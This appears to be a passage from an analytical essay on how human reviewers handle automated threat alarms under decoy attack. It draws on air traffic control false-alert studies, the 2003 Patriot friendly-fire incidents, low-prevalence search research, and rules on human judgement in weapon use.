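*False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) looked for the same effect in real work, using radar tracks and controllers' actions around 495 automatic warnings that two aircraft might come too close. Overall, 45 per cent of the warnings were false, with rates from 28 to 58 per cent. Controllers at centres with more false warnings left more warnings unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that they were ignoring true ones or responding late. A companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covers 497 warnings at five centres and reaches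 the same conclusion.

The share of false alarms does not explain why the controllers did better than the students, because 55 per cent of the controllers' warnings and 56 per cent of the students' alarms were true. Besides the warnings, the controllers had radar, on which they were already watching the aircraft, and they often changed an aircraft's course before the warning sounded. They could also judge many warnings at a glance, whereas the students had to do arithmetic with a badly designed gauge while controlling a joystick. Experience probably helped too. The study gives this explanation some support, since controllers relied on the system more, but acted on its warnings less, when the conflict between two aircraft was harder to visualise.

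At the airfield, the reviewer may not know that a drone exists until the alarm turns a camera towards it. Decoys are also designed to look real in the sensor data, so checking the data may not show whether an alarm is false. The reviewer's position is therefore more like the students' than the controllers', and a flood of false alarms would make the alarms much less reliable than in either study.

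Some air traffic systems produce many nuisance or false warnings. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 per cent of conflict warnings and 91 per cent of low-altitude warnings in US en-route control were a nuisance, though not necessarily false. They based this estimate on how long warnings lasted and how controllers responded. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts reviewed 315 conflict warnings from a West African centre over 11 months and judged 313 to be false. It warns that controllers may disregard such a system, and describes other tools they use to anticipate conflicts. The centre's records contained only two true warnings, too few to show whether controllers had become slower to respond to them.

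In tests with automatic target recognition, false alarms have not always reduced trust. In a mine-detection experiment where participants took advice from both a person and a machine, the machine's false alarm rate did not affect their trust in it.

In all of the experiments described here, the false alarms occurred at random or on a fixed schedule. An opponent could time them for the end of a shift, copy the objects that reviewers most often accept, and pause once reviewers had learned to dismiss the alarms. The results may therefore underestimate the effect of a deliberate campaign, although reviewers who knew they had an opponent might also be more careful.

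### Trusting the machine: Patriot in 2003

Operators can also trust a system too much. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes apparent over-reliance as a recognised problem in computer-supported decisions. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, over-reliance contributed to the US Patriot air defence system shooting down friendly aircraft.

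Patriot batteries mistook an American and a British fighter for enemy targets and shot them down in separate incidents, killing three crew members. Another battery mistakenly tracked a US fighter, and the pilot bombed the battery's radar. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* also reports that the system appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory counts the two losses as 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements, which is consistent with a total of nine missiles and two aircraft.

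There had been signs that the software was unreliable. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a battery, said in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) that crews saw false ballistic missiles on their screens, some of which were friendly aircraft while others corresponded to nothing. He said operators wondered whether the targets were real. As far as the published accounts show, no enemy had caused these false detections.

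The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, investigated the system's performance. It found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators "were trained to trust the system's software", as quoted in MIT Technology Review. The board said that heavy missile attacks would require such a design. But the United States and its allies had deployed 62 batteries, and Iraq fired few missiles at them. The crews were using this procedure when there were many more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles in the sky.

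Automation was only part of the cause. According to SpaceNews, the board also found that the electronic systems coalition aircraft used to identify themselves had "performed very poorly". So an operator who questioned the software could not rely on them to show that a target was friendly. The board called for more operator involvement, with changes to software, displays and training. The manufacturer replied that the report had confirmed that Patriot worked as designed, but the criticism is of the design itself, which left too little to the crew.

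Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* describes the main human failure as a loss of effective control, and defines effective control as operators, rather than the automated system, making the final decision to shoot. Restoring that control proved difficult. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory found that crews training on a new version of Patriot in 2005 and 2006 were completing the scheduled training without reaching the required performance. A crew that lacks the skill to question the system's recommendation has little choice but to accept it, even if the rules give the crew the final say.

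### Choosing which alarms to review

When reviewers cannot check every alarm, the software can rank alarms by risk. An attacker who learns the ranking rule can exploit it. If the software ranks fast objects first, the attacker can send fast decoys and slow weapons. If it ranks objects near a fuel depot first, the attacker can send the decoys there.

Reserving some review places for randomly selected alarms would limit the damage. In the worked example, reviewers can check 150 of 307 alarms. If all 160 decoy alarms outrank the real threats, reviewers who check the top 150 see no threats. If they instead check the top 120 and a random 30 of the rest, they see about eight. They would almost certainly find at least one, and so learn that the ranking had failed. If the ranking worked well, 120 places would still be more than enough for all the threats. These figures come from a calculation, not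 an experiment, and assume that reviewers recognise a threat when they see one.

The software can also group alarms that seem to share a cause, such as 40 similar tracks from the same direction, so the reviewer doesn't have to study the same background 40 times. Closing the whole group after a few checks is riskier. If one of the 40 tracks is an armed drone and the reviewer checks five, the chance of finding it is 12.5 per cent.

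Graded alerts label each alarm by confidence level, for example as possible, likely or nearly certain. In principle, operators could keep trusting the highest grade even if the lowest produced many false alarms. The grades would have to stay accurate under attack, but computed patterns and injected points can both receive high scores. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) left the benefits of graded alerts to further research, even for systems not under attack.

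Changing the question reviewers are asked may help more. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people chose the object that most resembled the target, instead of deciding whether a target was present. This eliminated the low-prevalence effect, but the effect returned when another team added a second step, in which people decided whether the chosen object really was a target. An airfield pipeline has the same two steps, since the detector selects candidates and the reviewer then decides yes or no. A defender with two interceptors left could instead ask the reviewer for the two most threatening objects on the screen, but the reviewer would then always name two, even when every object was a decoy.

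### Helping reviewers recognise a threat

The comparison between controllers and students gives some support for showing the sensor evidence behind an alarm. The evidence has to be easy to read, since the students had access to the gauge and still accepted a third of the false alarms. At the airfield, a camera image beside the radar track would probably help more than a table of radar measurements.

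A second sensor look before review reduces the number of alarms the reviewer sees and raises the share that are real threats. The filter in the worked example raised precision under attack from 15 to 23 per cent. In the simple model above, that increase alone would lower the reviewer's miss rate from 45 to 35 per cent. This prediction has not yet been tested with real reviewers.

Giving people more time for each image does not seem to be enough to remove the low-prevalence effect. Becker and colleagues list several measures that failed to remove it, including forcing a delay before answering, splitting each display into two halves, and showing people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. Having two people search has produced mixed results.

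There is better evidence for planting known targets among the images. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10 per cent of 250 displays. The researchers added 50 displays with feedback, either together in the middle or scattered throughout. Both arrangements helped the students find more real targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 per cent. A later experiment suggested that the planted targets worked because they made targets seem more common, and that the feedback was not essential.

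In this experiment, the method added 20 per cent more displays, and students spent about 8 per cent longer on each real display without a target. An overloaded review team may not have that time. The benefit also applied mainly to targets that resembled the planted ones, so practice images of slow, propeller-driven drones might do little to help reviewers recognize jet-powered ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study of seven approaches. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases were no better for sensitivity than having two people read each image.

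Airports already test screeners with Threat Image Projection software, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and notifies screeners when they have found one. In the United States, a screener whose monthly score falls below a set standard has to take further training. Evans and colleagues suggest a similar audit for radiology. Such tests measure how often reviewers miss the threats that supervisors thought to plant. Random audits of rejected alarms can also reveal unfamiliar threats, but the auditor needs better information than the first reviewer had, because an auditor who sees the same misleading clip may repeat the error.

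Supervisors could also exaggerate how many targets their reviewers have missed. Caruso and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which this reversed the usual bias, so that observers reported cancer too readily. This is a poor remedy for large numbers of decoys, because reviewers would pass more of them to the interceptors. It would also require supervisors to mislead their reviewers.

Rotating reviewers could reduce fatigue, but a fresh reviewer would still face the same share of real threats. Becker and colleagues gave every participant 50 practice displays to let them adjust to how rare the targets were, which suggests that expectations can change within a short session. Reviewers might benefit from a brief practice session with frequent targets before each shift. Becker and colleagues propose that reviewers take a break when their score on planted targets falls.

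Reviewers can also learn what harmless objects look like. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training*, novices studied 14 categories of permitted item and then searched simulated luggage for anything that did not belong. This training helped them search effectively without examples of every threat. Training on captured decoys could help reviewers in the same way, as long as the enemy does not disguise weapons as decoys.

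### Rules on human judgement, and training to overrule

Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It neither requires a person to approve every shot nor sets a minimum time for a decision. The European Union's AI Act, which exempts military systems, requires that people overseeing high-risk systems can override them and are aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. According to Defense One, Lieutenant General He Lei of China argued in 2024 that humans should keep authority over life and death.

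None of these positions gives the reviewer more time. Suppose 40 drones appear together two kilometres from the airfield and arrive 100 seconds later. One operator who must approve each shot has 2.5 seconds per drone. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students took nearly two seconds to respond to a single gauge when they distrusted the aid. The operator could satisfy a rule that a human must decide by pressing a button for every drone without judging any of them.

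A more useful requirement would limit how many decisions one operator may have to make in a minute and state what the system does with the rest. If the system fires when the operator doesn't answer, it will use interceptors on decoys, and if it holds fire, real drones will get through. Commanders can choose the default in advance for each situation. A city under missile attack might need the system to fire by default, while a battery in airspace full of friendly aircraft, as in Iraq, would usually need it to hold fire.

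Chinese military writers have proposed war games in which officers practice overruling deceived software, according to Defense One. Instructors would see when and why an officer overrides a wrong recommendation. The article also urges the United States to give its training opponents deception equipment and to use real and false targets in every major exercise. It gives no measurements of whether officers improve.

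Such exercises need to include many cases in which the software is right. An officer who overrules every recommendation will catch every deception but also reject every true warning, so a score that counts only justified overrides would reward that behaviour. If observers adjust to how often they see a target, officers who train mainly on decoys may also expect decoys in combat and dismiss real weapons. Instructors could vary the share of decoys between exercises without announcing it, then compare how many real threats each officer rejected and how long each decision took.
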